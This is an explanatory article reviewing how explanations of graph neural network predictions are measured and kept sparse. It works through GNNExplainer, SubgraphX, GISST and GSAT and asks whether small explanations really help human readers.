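# Sparsity and faithfulness in explanations of graph neural networks

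## What does an explanation of a graph neural network show?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of objects (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). Molecules, social networks and citation records can all be represented as graphs, and applications of GNNs include drug discovery, traffic prediction and recommendation. A GNN doesn't give reasons for its predictions, so since 2019 researchers have developed methods for explaining single predictions, most of which mark the nodes or edges that mattered. Researchers usually want these explanations to be sparse, meaning that they mark little of the graph, and faithful, meaning that they identify what the network relied on. These goals can conflict, because a single prediction may depend on hundreds of nodes.

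### Graphs and message passing

Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks*, describe how different kinds of data can be represented as graphs. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it. Cora, a citation network used to test many explanation methods, contains 2,708 papers, each with 1,433 features that record the words in the paper. The task is to sort the papers into seven classes.

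Most GNNs work by message passing. The general form of the scheme comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who wanted to predict the quantum-mechanical properties of small organic molecules and showed that at least eight earlier models fitted one framework. In each round, or layer, every node collects messages from its direct neighbours, combines them (by adding them up, for example), and uses the result to update its own representation. In symbols, for a node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ at layer $\ell$:

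$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{update}\left(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \mathrm{aggregate}\{h_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

The starting value $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's own feature list.

In an example graph, four nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C–D. Each node has a single feature, and its new value is its old value plus its neighbours' old values.

| Node | Feature | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
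|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 9 | 22 |
| C | −1 | 4 | 8 | 23 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

For instance, B's first update is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. If D's feature is 4 instead of 3, A's value is the same after the first and second rounds, but after the third it is 15 instead of 14, because D is three edges away from A and information travels one edge per round. A real GNN uses vectors instead of single numbers and also applies learned weights and a non-linear function in each round, but information travels along the same paths.

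After the last round, in node classification, the network turns each node's final representation into a label for that node, such as the class of a paper. In graph classification, it pools the final representations of all nodes into one and uses that to label the whole graph, for example as a molecule that does or does not cause mutations.

### How much of the graph a prediction draws on

A prediction's computation graph consists of the nodes and edges whose information can reach it. For a single node in an L-layer network, this is the L-hop neighbourhood, everything within L steps of the node. *AGL* (2020), a paper on an industrial system for graph learning, states as a theorem that this neighbourhood contains the information that is both sufficient and necessary for computing the node's representation. The argument is that a node starts with only its own features and each layer draws only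 on direct neighbours, so the reach grows by one hop per layer. In graph classification, the pooling step brings in every node, so the computation graph is the entire input.

These neighbourhoods grow quickly with the number of layers. If every node reached adds ten new neighbours, a three-layer network uses 1,111 nodes to predict one label, counting the node itself, 10 neighbours, 100 neighbours of neighbours and 1,000 nodes beyond those. In general, the size grows as $d^L$ for $L$ layers and an average of $d$ neighbours. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) treats this growth as a serious obstacle to computing on large graphs.

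Real graphs are less regular, since neighbourhoods overlap and some nodes have very few links. Akkas and Azad (2024), in *GNNShap*, counted the edges that feed two-layer predictions for 100 test nodes in each of six datasets. The average was 159 in Cora and 858 in a network of Facebook pages, and one node in a network of physics co-authors had 10,530. These counts leave out edges whose messages could not arrive within two rounds, which removes 78 edges per prediction on average in Cora. In a graph of 13,752 Amazon products, Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *Zorro*, found two-layer computation graphs of more than 6,000 nodes. With four layers, predictions can draw on far more nodes. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupling the Depth and Scope of Graph Neural Networks*, put the average four-hop neighbourhood in the product graph ogbn-products at about 600,000 nodes, a quarter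 of the graph.

All these figures measure what can reach a prediction, but not how much of it affects the prediction. Zeng and colleagues expect most of those 600,000 nodes to be barely relevant to the central node.

### What an explanation looks like

An explanation of a graph neural network (GNN) usually aims "to identify an important subgraph of the input graph", as *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) puts it. That paper counts GNNExplainer among the earliest and most influential explanation methods. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues presented it in *GNNExplainer* (2019) as the first general method for explaining GNNs. One of their tests used 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a species of bacterium. In the molecules they show, the method marked a ring of carbon atoms and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic.

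Such a picture comes from a mask, a set of numbers with one entry per node or per edge. A soft mask gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1, while a hard mask keeps the entry or drops it. Nitrobenzene, for example, has 14 atoms and 14 bonds: six in the carbon ring, five from carbon to hydrogen, one from the ring to the nitrogen, and two from the nitrogen to the oxygens. Suppose an explainer gives a weight of 0.9 to each of the three bonds at the nitrogen, 0.6 to each ring bond and 0.1 to each bond to hydrogen. To get a subgraph from this soft mask, someone has to choose a rule. For the same network and mask, a threshold of 0.5 keeps nine bonds, the ring together with the NO₂ group, while a top-k rule with k = 3 keeps only the NO₂ group and its bond to the ring.

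Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in their survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, that most methods score every edge and then need a threshold to produce a subgraph. Whoever produces an explanation therefore often chooses its size, so size alone is not evidence of how many nodes the network used. Ying and colleagues set the maximum size from prior knowledge, using the size of the known correct answer on their synthetic graphs and ten on real data.

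An edge mask is fairly easy to convert into a node mask, and vice versa. Selecting edges also selects the nodes at their ends. For soft masks, *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, splits each edge's weight equally between its two nodes. Many methods also mark individual features, such as particular words in a paper, but the subgraph consists of the marked nodes and edges.

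### Post-hoc explainers and self-explainable networks

GNNExplainer is a post-hoc explainer, meaning that it explains a trained network without changing it. Trying every possible subgraph is infeasible because their number grows exponentially (14 bonds allow 16,384 selections). *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes how methods of this kind search over soft masks instead. The explainer starts with some weight on every edge, runs the fixed network on the weighted graph, and measures how far the prediction falls short of the original label. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce that loss, usually under an added constraint that favours small masks, and finally keeps the k edges with the highest weights.

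Some other post-hoc explainers compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Others fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour around one prediction and derive the explanation from that model. GNNShap runs the network on thousands of random selections of edges to estimate each edge's Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of its average contribution. All these methods explain the network through a second computation, which can be wrong, so their explanations need to be checked for faithfulness.

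A self-explainable GNN has the explanation built in. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two GNNs, an extractor (which the paper calls a "detector") that selects a subgraph and a classifier that predicts the label from that subgraph alone. This design only partly guarantees faithfulness. The extractor takes the whole graph as input, so the subgraph shows what the classifier received but not why the extractor selected it. The extractor normally outputs scores between 0 and 1, and a threshold or a top-k rule turns them into the subgraph.

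### Sparse, faithful, plausible

Sparsity measures how little of the input an explanation marks. It is most often computed as one minus the fraction of the input that is marked, though soft masks need a different formula. It cannot be the only standard, because an explanation that marks nothing would score best.

Azzolin and colleagues define two sides of faithfulness, sufficiency and necessity, through changes to the graph. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction holds when the marked part stays fixed and the rest of the graph changes. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the marked part is altered and the rest stays fixed. In the earlier row of four nodes, the network's value for A after two rounds is 2A + 2B + C, which is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and D has no effect. The network could label A "positive" if this value is above zero, with A and B marked as the explanation. If features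 can range from −2 to 3, as in a similar four-node example by Funke and colleagues, the total stays at 4 or more whatever C becomes, so the explanation is sufficient for the label. Setting A and B to zero leaves −1, which changes the label, so by this test the explanation is also necessary.

Whether a set of nodes counts as sufficient depends on the test. B alone seems sufficient if A and C are set to zero, because the total is then 4, but if both are set to −2, the total falls to −2 and the label changes. Funke and colleagues built their example to expose this weakness in tests that use one fixed replacement value. A stricter reader might also want the total to stay at exactly 5, not just the label to stay the same. A and B would then no longer suffice, because any change in C changes the total, and the explanation would have to include every node that influenced the prediction.

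Faithfulness has two sides, sufficiency and necessity, and Azzolin and colleagues point out that larger explanations are likely to be more sufficient but less necessary. The full input is sufficient by default because there is nothing outside it to change. Rathee and colleagues accept that the full input counts as faithful, but they ask for sparsity, arguing that people find shorter explanations easier to analyse.

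Plausibility is a separate quality, which Li and colleagues define as how convincing an explanation is to humans. In the mutagenicity example, GNNExplainer's explanation is plausible because marking NO₂ agrees with chemistry, but this does not establish that the network relied on NO₂. If the network had picked up an accidental regularity in the data, a faithful explanation would show that regularity and would look wrong to a chemist. Rathee and colleagues therefore object to calling an explanation "accurate" because it matches human reasoning.

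### Few nodes to read, hundreds in use

Capping an explanation of the 1,111-node example at ten nodes leaves out 1,101 nodes that fed into the prediction. Whether that matters depends on how the network computed its label. Ying and colleagues assume that some edges carry the important messages while others mostly dilute the signal, so that a small subgraph performs the same computation without the noise. Azzolin and colleagues note that the field takes the existence of "truly relevant" elements for granted. The assumption is reasonable for a molecule whose label depends on one chemical group, where an explanation of a few atoms can be both sparse and faithful. It is harder to defend for a network that adds up small contributions from several hundred neighbours. An explainer capped at ten nodes will still return ten, even though no ten of those neighbours account for the prediction.

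## How is sparsity measured, and how do explainers impose it?

Researchers mainly measure the sparsity of an explanation in three ways: by the share of the input it leaves unmarked, by an absolute limit on the number of marked nodes or edges, and by the entropy of the mask, which reflects how evenly the mask spreads its weight. These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Explainers also differ in how they keep explanations small, and one way is to impose an absolute limit, such as ten nodes.

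### Share, count and entropy

Li and colleagues give the most common formula:

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{m}{M}$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the explanation subgraph and $M$ is the number of edges in the original graph, so a higher value means a smaller explanation. The formula also works for nodes, but it can give a different value. In the nitrobenzene example, the top-k rule keeps three of 14 bonds, which gives an edge sparsity of 0.79. Those three bonds touch four of the 14 atoms, so the node sparsity is 0.71.

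The choice of $M$ can matter much more. Suppose the neighbourhood of 1,111 nodes from the earlier example lies in a graph of 100,000 nodes, and an explanation marks all 1,111, leaving out nothing that the network could have used. Its sparsity is 0 if $M$ is the size of the computation graph, but 0.99 if $M$ is the size of the whole graph. A sparsity value for node classification is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which $M$ it uses.

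An absolute cap avoids this problem because it has no denominator. It limits the explanation subgraph to $K$ nodes (or edges), whatever the size of the graph. Ying and colleagues used an absolute cap of ten on real data.

Both measures need a hard mask. For soft masks, Rathee and colleagues use entropy instead, a definition they take from Zorro. The calculation first divides each weight by the sum of all weights, so that the results $p_i$ add up to 1, and then computes

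$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Lower entropy means a sparser explanation, whereas in the share formula higher values do. The entropy is 0 when one node has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln M$, when all $M$ nodes have the same weight. A hard mask that keeps $k$ nodes has an entropy of $\ln k$, so $e^H$ is a convenient effective count, the number of equally weighted nodes that would give the same entropy.

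For example, suppose a mask gives one node a weight of 0.55 and nine others a weight of 0.05 each, so the weights add up to 1. The large weight contributes 0.33 to the entropy and the nine small ones contribute 1.35 together, for a total of 1.68 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The effective count is about 5.3 nodes. For the same mask, a threshold of 0.5 would keep one of the ten nodes, for a sparsity of 0.9, while counting every node with a non-zero weight would include all ten, for a sparsity of 0.

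### Where the measures disagree

Even for hard masks, where no one has to choose a threshold, the measures can disagree.

| Explanation | 1 − m/M | Within a ten-node cap? | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 25 nodes | 0.88 | yes | 1.10 |
| 10 of 25 nodes | 0.60 | yes | 2.30 |
| 10 of 1,111 nodes | 0.99 | yes | 2.30 |
| 111 of 1,111 nodes | 0.90 | no | 4.71 |

The share formula gives a higher sparsity for 111 marked nodes in a large neighbourhood than for three marked atoms in a molecule. The cap and the entropy give the opposite order. If we want sparsity because people have to read the explanation, the share is the wrong measure here, since a reader has to look at 111 nodes in one case and three in the other.

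A fixed share can also be too strict for small graphs. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of about 18 atoms per molecule in MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules. Marking the three atoms of one NO₂ group in a molecule of that size gives a sparsity of 0.83. Reaching 0.9 would mean leaving out part of the group, although the whole group is the sort of answer a chemist hopes to see.

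Entropy also has problems. It ignores the overall scale of the weights because it divides by their sum. Ten nodes with weights of 0.01 get the same entropy as ten nodes with weights of 1, even though an explainer that returns 0.01 everywhere has found almost nothing important. Small leftover weights also add up in large neighbourhoods. If one node has a weight of 1 and the other 1,110 have 0.01 each, the effective count is about 827, yet a picture of this mask would show one dark node and a faint background. The count may be misleading, but it is a better description than "one node" if the faint nodes together determine the network's prediction.

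### Fidelity at equal sparsity

Researchers often report sparsity together with fidelity plus, the drop in the predicted probability after deleting the explanation subgraph. Larger explanations tend to score higher on fidelity plus because deleting them removes more of the graph. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare explainers at similar levels of sparsity. The levels aren't exactly equal because the researchers can't fully control the sparsity each method produces.

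This is a reasonable way to compare two explainers on the same graph, but Li and colleagues object to using it across different nodes or graphs. At a sparsity of 0.5, a node with four neighbours might lose two of them and change its label, while a node with 400 neighbours loses 200 and may keep its label because the other 200 still support it. The two fidelity values then differ even if the explainer did equally well on both nodes, and an average over a dataset mixes such cases.

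Li and colleagues propose turning the procedure around. They fix how closely the explanation must reproduce the prediction and then look for the smallest explanation that does so. Their measure of closeness, explanation confidence, compares the probability of the predicted class on the full graph $G$ with its probability on the explanation subgraph $G_S$ alone:

$$1 - \frac{|P(c \mid G) - P(c \mid G_S)|}{P(c \mid G)}$$

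Confidence is the probability on the subgraph divided by the probability on the full graph, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.75. For each confidence threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05, the highest sparsity that still reaches the threshold is found for each node and averaged over nodes.

The explanations whose sizes are compared now have to meet the same standard of faithfulness, but the proposal has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues state that the confidence always lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall below 0 when the subgraph makes the network much more certain. With seven classes, as in Cora, the winning class may have a probability of only 0.4 on the full graph, and if that rises to 0.9 on the subgraph, the formula gives −0.25. They also still report size as a share, so an average sparsity of 0.9 can again mean two nodes in one case and a hundred in another.

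### Counting changes until the prediction flips

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, a framework for industrial users from July 2026, use a measure that depends on the network's behaviour instead of the mask alone. They call it effective compactness. For edges, the procedure is as follows:

1. Rank all edges in the computation graph by the explainer's scores.
2. Delete the top edge and run the network again.
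3. Keep deleting edges in order until the predicted class changes.
4. Record the number of deletions, or 100 if the class hasn't changed by then. (If the computation graph has fewer than 100 edges, the limit is the number of edges.)

For node features, the procedure replaces values instead of deleting them, using values from a typical example that the network assigns to another class. The final score is the lowest count over several such examples. Regression tasks have no class to change, so the count stops once the output has moved past a set threshold. Lower scores are better in every version.

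The averages in the benchmark are fairly high. On node classification, Input×Gradient, a simple method that multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input, had the best score for features at 25.1 changes, and it needed 38.4 edge deletions. GNNExplainer needed 32.2 feature changes and 42.8 edge deletions. GraphMask, which learns which edges are unnecessary to a network, needed 82.6 and 61.4. Anything above 100 counts as 100, so these averages understate the hardest cases.

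A score can be high because the explainer ranked unimportant edges first or because the network relies on many edges. Suppose a network labels a node positive when at least 250 of its 400 neighbours have some property, and all 400 have it. Even with a perfect ranking, it then takes 151 deletions to change the label, and the effective compactness is 100, which is a bad score.

Nerini and colleagues also report no significant trade-off between effective compactness and "pertinence", their measure of faithfulness. Pertinence is the share of steps at which changes in the explainer's order lower the output more than changes in a random order. The result is weaker evidence against a conflict between sparsity and faithfulness than it may seem, because both measures use the same series of changes, so an explainer that puts the influential inputs first will do well on both. Neither measure tests whether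 a short list of edges accounts for the prediction.

The framework recommends thresholds for acceptable explanations. For features, effective compactness should be at most 10% of all features in node tasks and at most 25% in link tasks. The limit is higher for link tasks because they involve two nodes. There is no threshold for edges because the number of edges varies too much between graphs. Nerini and colleagues advise users to set their own baseline on a representative sample.

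These limits come from the benchmark of eight explainers and five datasets, not from a study of what people can understand. Nerini and colleagues also give two different reasons for stopping at 100. In the main text, they call it "a comprehensibility limit rather than a mere computational bound", but in the appendix they say the cap is there for computational tractability. They report no test of the first reason, which is a claim about human readers.

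The 10% rule also has the same weakness as other relative measures. It allows one change on one of the synthetic datasets, which has 16 features, and 143 changes on Cora, which has 1,433. Effective compactness can never exceed 100, so every explanation of a Cora prediction passes, including one that ranks the features at random.

### GNNExplainer's penalties

GNNExplainer, from 2019, is the origin of the common approach of adding a cost for size to the explainer's objective. Ying and colleagues start with the constraint that the explanation has at most $K_M$ nodes. They then learn a soft mask with a weight $w_e$ for every edge $e$. Without the terms for node features and for smoothness across the graph, the method minimises

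$$-\ln P(y \mid w) + \alpha \sum_e w_e + \beta \sum_e h(w_e)$$

where $P(y \mid w)$ is the probability of the original label on the weighted graph. The sum of the weights is the size penalty, with $\alpha = 0.005$. The function $h(w) = -w \ln w - (1-w)\ln(1-w)$ is an entropy penalty on each edge separately. It is highest (0.69) at a weight of 0.5 and falls to 0 at weights of 0 and 1, so it pushes the explainer to decide between keeping an edge and dropping it.

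This entropy differs from the one Rathee and colleagues use to measure sparsity. If every edge has a weight of 1, each $h(w_e)$ is 0, its best value, but the entropy of the normalised mask is at its maximum, its worst value. GNNExplainer's entropy term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, and only the penalty on the sum of the weights favours small explanations.

The strength of the size penalty depends on the size of the graph. With 14 bonds, all at full weight, it adds only 0.07 to the objective. If the label's probability starts at 0.90, removing every bond lowers the objective only if the probability stays above about 0.84. With 1,000 edges at full weight, the penalty is 5. Removing half of them lowers it by 2.5, which outweighs a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.08. The same coefficient therefore has little effect on a small molecule but can outweigh the prediction on a large neighbourhood.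 Ying and colleagues used the same value in all experiments, where the computation graphs had fewer than 100 nodes.

The penalties change the ranking of the edges but don't set the explanation's final size, which depends largely on $K_M$. After 100 to 300 rounds of optimisation, Ying and colleagues look for the highest threshold that leaves a connected explanation of at least $K_M$ nodes, and they keep all edges tied at that threshold. The procedure therefore uses $K_M$ as a minimum size, although the definition makes it a maximum.

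### SubgraphX's node limit

SubgraphX, by Yuan and colleagues, limits the number of nodes in an explanation instead of penalizing its size. It looks for the highest-scoring connected subgraph within that limit, which the paper calls $N_{\min}$ even though it is an upper bound. The limit is meant to keep explanations "succinct enough", and Yuan and colleagues require connected subgraphs because they consider disconnected nodes hard to understand.

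The search starts from the whole input graph, or from the computation graph when the task is to classify a single node. Each step removes one node and its edges, and if this disconnects the graph, the search keeps only the largest connected piece. A run ends when the subgraph is within the limit. The algorithm does 20 runs, using the scores from earlier runs to choose more promising removals, and returns the best of the subgraphs left at the end of each run.

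The score is a Shapley value for the subgraph as a whole. SubgraphX estimates it by picking 100 random sets of nearby nodes and averaging the change in the network's output when the subgraph is added to each set, with the features of all absent nodes set to zero. A subgraph can therefore score well because of how it interacts with its surroundings, even if it wouldn't produce the label alone.

A smaller subgraph does not score higher for its size. Each run stops as soon as the subgraph is within the limit, so the results usually have close to the maximum number of nodes. In one test on molecules averaging 25 atoms, Yuan and colleagues used subgraphs with fewer than 15 nodes. A 14-atom explanation would meet that limit but include more than half of an average molecule, giving a sparsity of only 0.44.

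### GISST's penalty on the mean edge weight

In a self-explainable GNN, unlike in post-hoc explainers, the penalty on explanation size can be part of the network's training and so affect the network itself. *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presented an early version, GISST. A small extractor computes an importance probability for each edge from the features of the two nodes it connects. The classifier receives the graph with these probabilities as edge weights, and the extractor and classifier are trained together.

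GISST's training loss combines the classification error with two penalties on edges, the mean edge probability and an entropy term that pushes each probability towards 0 or 1. It applies the same two penalties to node features. Lin and colleagues print the entropy term without its minus sign, as does a later summary in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025). With a positive coefficient, that formula would push probabilities towards 0.5, so an implementation needs the opposite sign to get the effect that Lin and colleagues describe.

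The two papers also compute the mean differently. Lin and colleagues divide the sum by $N^2$, the number of entries in a matrix of all node pairs, while Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues divide by the number of edges. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with 10,000 directed edges, each with weight 1, the mean is 0.01 by the first formula and 1 by the second. For this graph, a coefficient chosen for one formula would be a hundred times too strong or too weak in the other.

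Using a mean also changes how the penalty grows. GNNExplainer's sum penalizes every edge at the same rate, so the total rises with the size of the graph. If the mean is over edges, the total can't exceed the coefficient, but each edge adds less in a larger graph. Keeping 100 extra edges adds half the coefficient when the graph has 200 edges and 1% of it when the graph has 10,000. The share formula for measuring sparsity also gives each extra edge less weight in a larger graph.

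Lin and colleagues suggest tuning the penalty coefficients for classification performance, and conclude that the resulting sparsity is useful for the task. This is a sensible way to remove noise from the input, but it doesn't make the result readable, because the sparsity that gives the best accuracy may be far from what a person can inspect. To draw an explanation, Lin and colleagues use a threshold that keeps at least a chosen number of nodes, 15 for their real datasets.

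### GSAT and the prior r

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced graph stochastic attention (GSAT), which limits information instead of size. Its extractor gives each edge a probability $p$, and during training each edge is kept at random with that probability. An edge with $p = 0.7$ is missing 30% of the time, which makes it harder for the classifier to use. If the edge matters for the label, training can reduce the error by raising $p$ towards 1.

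Without a cost, the extractor could set every $p$ to 1 and remove the randomness altogether. GSAT therefore compares the probabilities with a prior, a reference distribution that keeps every edge with the same probability $r$. For each edge, the loss includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

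This term comes from the information bottleneck, which aims to keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the input. The information that the selected subgraph contains about the full graph is hard to compute, but the divergence gives an upper bound on it. If every edge had probability $r$ regardless of the input, the selection would reveal nothing about which edges matter.

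So an edge's probability returns to $r$ when the label gives no reason to change it. The penalty per edge at two example values of $r$ shows how this affects the explanation's size.

| Edge probability p | Cost if r = 0.7 | Cost if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.30 |

With $r = 0.7$, the penalty for always dropping an edge is more than three times the penalty for always keeping it, so an irrelevant edge's probability of being kept tends to stay near 0.7. If 100 of 1,000 edges matter and reach a probability of 1 while the rest stay at 0.7, a random sample contains 730 edges on average. A low $r$ favours small subgraphs, but it also heavily penalises keeping important edges.

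The important edges are those whose probability rises clearly above the prior $r$, so any threshold has to lie between $r$ and 1. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would keep all 1,000 edges. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) describes the prior as an estimate of how likely each edge is to be important. That description can mislead, because only 10% of the edges in the example were important even though $r$ was 0.7.

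Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues show that GSAT can still favour small subgraphs, although Miao, Liu and Li present its lack of a sparsity assumption as an advantage. They consider an idealised case in which the network makes no errors and each edge probability is either $r$ or 1. An edge at $r$ then adds nothing to the divergence and each edge at 1 adds $\ln(1/r)$, so the divergence acts as a fixed penalty per selected edge, much like GISST's penalty. The loss is lowest when the extractor selects the smallest subgraph that gets the right label.

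Real training may end far from that ideal. The penalty for keeping an edge at 1 is 2.30 at $r = 0.1$ but only 0.11 at $r = 0.9$, and the network will keep many edges at 1 if each improves the prediction by more than its penalty. The probabilities of the other edges may also be scattered around $r$ rather than exactly equal to it. GSAT then produces a ranking without an obvious cutoff, and a top-k rule usually sets the size of the explanation.

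### What recent work still uses

These objectives are still in use. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues treat GISST's penalty and GSAT's divergence as representative of how self-explainable GNNs are trained today, and list GMT, a 2024 method, as using GSAT's objective. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, from January 2026, describes GSAT's prior and divergence in detail.

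GNNExplainer remains a standard comparison among post-hoc explainers, and Nerini and colleagues include it in their 2026 benchmark. They leave out SubgraphX because it doesn't meet their requirements, which include scoring both edges and features and handling regression as well as classification. Input×Gradient, the method they recommend for most tasks, has no size penalty, node limit or prior. It scores every edge and feature, and their software shows the user the top k.

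## Why are explanations that mark many nodes judged poor for people?

Explainers that score every node usually show only the top few, mainly to help the reader. Researchers defend this on the grounds that people can keep only a few items in mind at once, that they expect an explanation to pick out a few causes, and that an explanation that marks nearly everything rules out almost nothing. Psychologists have evidence for the first two claims, but it comes from tasks quite unlike reading a marked graph. The third is a matter of logic and applies to any reader, human or not. Several research teams have shown explanations of GNNs to people, but none tested whether people understand a GNN better when fewer nodes are marked.

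### Limited working memory

Papers on GNN explanations often justify a size limit by appealing to human memory. Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, limit their subgraphs to seven nodes and their feature lists to seven features. They cite a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller as evidence that seven pieces of information are an optimal amount to receive, process and recall. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, also cap the number of nodes because of the "limit of human cognitive bandwidth". Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, argue that a two-hop neighbourhood with hundreds or thousands of nodes is more than people can take in.

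George Miller's article, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed several kinds of experiment. In some, people identified single tones from a known set and began to make mistakes once the set had more than about six tones. In others, people heard a list of digits or words once and could repeat about seven items from memory. In the experiment closest to viewing a drawn graph, dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, and people reported their number without error up to five or six. Miller described limits rather than an ideal number of items, and suspected that the similarity between the numbers was a coincidence. Nelson Cowan's later review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), put the limit nearer four items when people can't rehearse or group them.

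These experiments didn't have people study a picture that stayed in view. Someone reading an explanation subgraph can look back at any node or take notes, so a larger subgraph may slow them down without stopping them from understanding it. Memory still matters when they have to combine nodes, for instance to judge whether one group of neighbours outweighs another.

Both reviews also count chunks, units that a person already knows, instead of single items. George Miller describes a man who learned to group binary digits and could then repeat 40 of them in a row. Similarly, a chemist looking at nitrobenzene sees two familiar units, the carbon ring and the NO₂ group, although together they have nine atoms. A cap of seven nodes would exclude this explanation, yet seven unfamiliar papers from a citation network could be harder to remember than those nine atoms. Even when single items are counted,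 the explanations in *GraphXAIN* exceed the limit that is supposed to justify them, since seven nodes and seven features make 14 items without the edges.

The right size for an explanation may therefore depend on the reader. *EiX-GNN* (Raison, Bourdon and Helbert, 2023) builds this idea into an explainer, with a setting $p$ between 0 and 1 that represents the reader's background. The method samples subgraphs that contain a share $p$ of the nodes and combines them into importance scores. In the paper's example, the nodes are users in a Reddit discussion. At $p = 0.05$ the explanation highlights the few users who reply to most of the others, while at $p = 0.7$ it also gives weight to users who took part only once.

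Raison and colleagues recommend the denser explanation for readers who know little about the subject and the sparser one for specialists, which reverses the common assumption that beginners need the smallest explanation. This makes some sense, since a beginner may want an overview while a specialist is looking for one detail. But they did not use any readers to test this recommendation or their warning that redundant information "may flood" the user.

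### The expectation of a few causes

People leave out causes even when they could remember them all. Most people asked why a house burned down would mention a faulty heater and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to argue that people select only some of the causes when they explain an event. They rarely expect a complete list, and they often want to know why one thing happened instead of another.

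A few nodes can be enough to explain why a network gave a node one label rather than another, even when the network uses many. Suppose a network labels a paper "Theory" and the paper has 40 neighbours. If 37 of them raise the scores for "Theory" and "Neural Networks" equally, only the other three can explain why "Theory" scored higher. A reader who wants to know where the whole "Theory" score came from still needs all 40.

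Tania Lombrozo tested the preference for few causes in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007). Participants read about aliens with two symptoms and chose between explanations, such as one disease that caused both symptoms or two diseases that caused one each. They tended to prefer the single disease, and needed disproportionately strong probabilistic evidence to choose two diseases instead.

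Lombrozo measured which explanation people chose, but not whether it helped them predict anything. The explanations she tested were competing guesses about unknown facts, so simplicity might reasonably count as a sign of truth. But when a GNN has used 200 neighbours, an explanation that lists five of them describes only part of a known computation, so it is not a simpler hypothesis about the prediction.

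Other evidence goes against a general preference for few causes. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, 2017), people judged explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and other websites. They did not rate simpler explanations higher, and they preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues suggest that readers want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. This is close to sufficiency, which means that the marked part of the graph is enough to determine the prediction.

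### Marking everything rules nothing out

An explanation informs the reader partly through what it leaves unmarked. If an explainer marks ten nodes in the 1,111-node neighbourhood, it also implies that the reader can ignore the other 1,101. If it marks 1,100, the reader can ignore only 11 and has learned very little, because the network's design already determines which nodes can affect the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly faithful explanation can be uninformative in this way.

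Marking everything also hides the differences between predictions. If an explainer marks every bond in every molecule, harmful and harmless molecules get the same explanation, so a chemist can't use it to find out what distinguishes them.

This problem is separate from the limits of human memory, because a program with unlimited memory would learn just as little from a mask that keeps every node. Marking all four nodes of the row A–B–C–D, for example, is easy to remember but excludes nothing. How much an explanation rules out depends on the share of nodes it marks, so the share formula suits that argument. An absolute cap suits the argument about memory, which depends on the number of marked nodes.

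A dense explanation can still be very informative if it ranks the nodes, as a soft mask does when its weights on all 1,111 nodes range from 0.9 to 0.01. The objection to dense explanations is strongest when the weights are nearly equal. Even then, it can be true and useful to say that every node mattered about equally. Someone investigating a fraud alert that rests on 300 small signals would know not to look for one suspicious account. A picture with 300 dark nodes is a clumsy way to show this, but a picture with only ten would suggest that those ten accounts were the problem.

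### Acceptance and preference in studies of GNN explanations

Whether people do better with smaller explanations is an empirical question, and "better" could mean that they prefer the explanation, read it faster, predict the network's behaviour more accurately, or notice more of its mistakes. The studies of GNN explanations mostly measured preference or a similar judgement.

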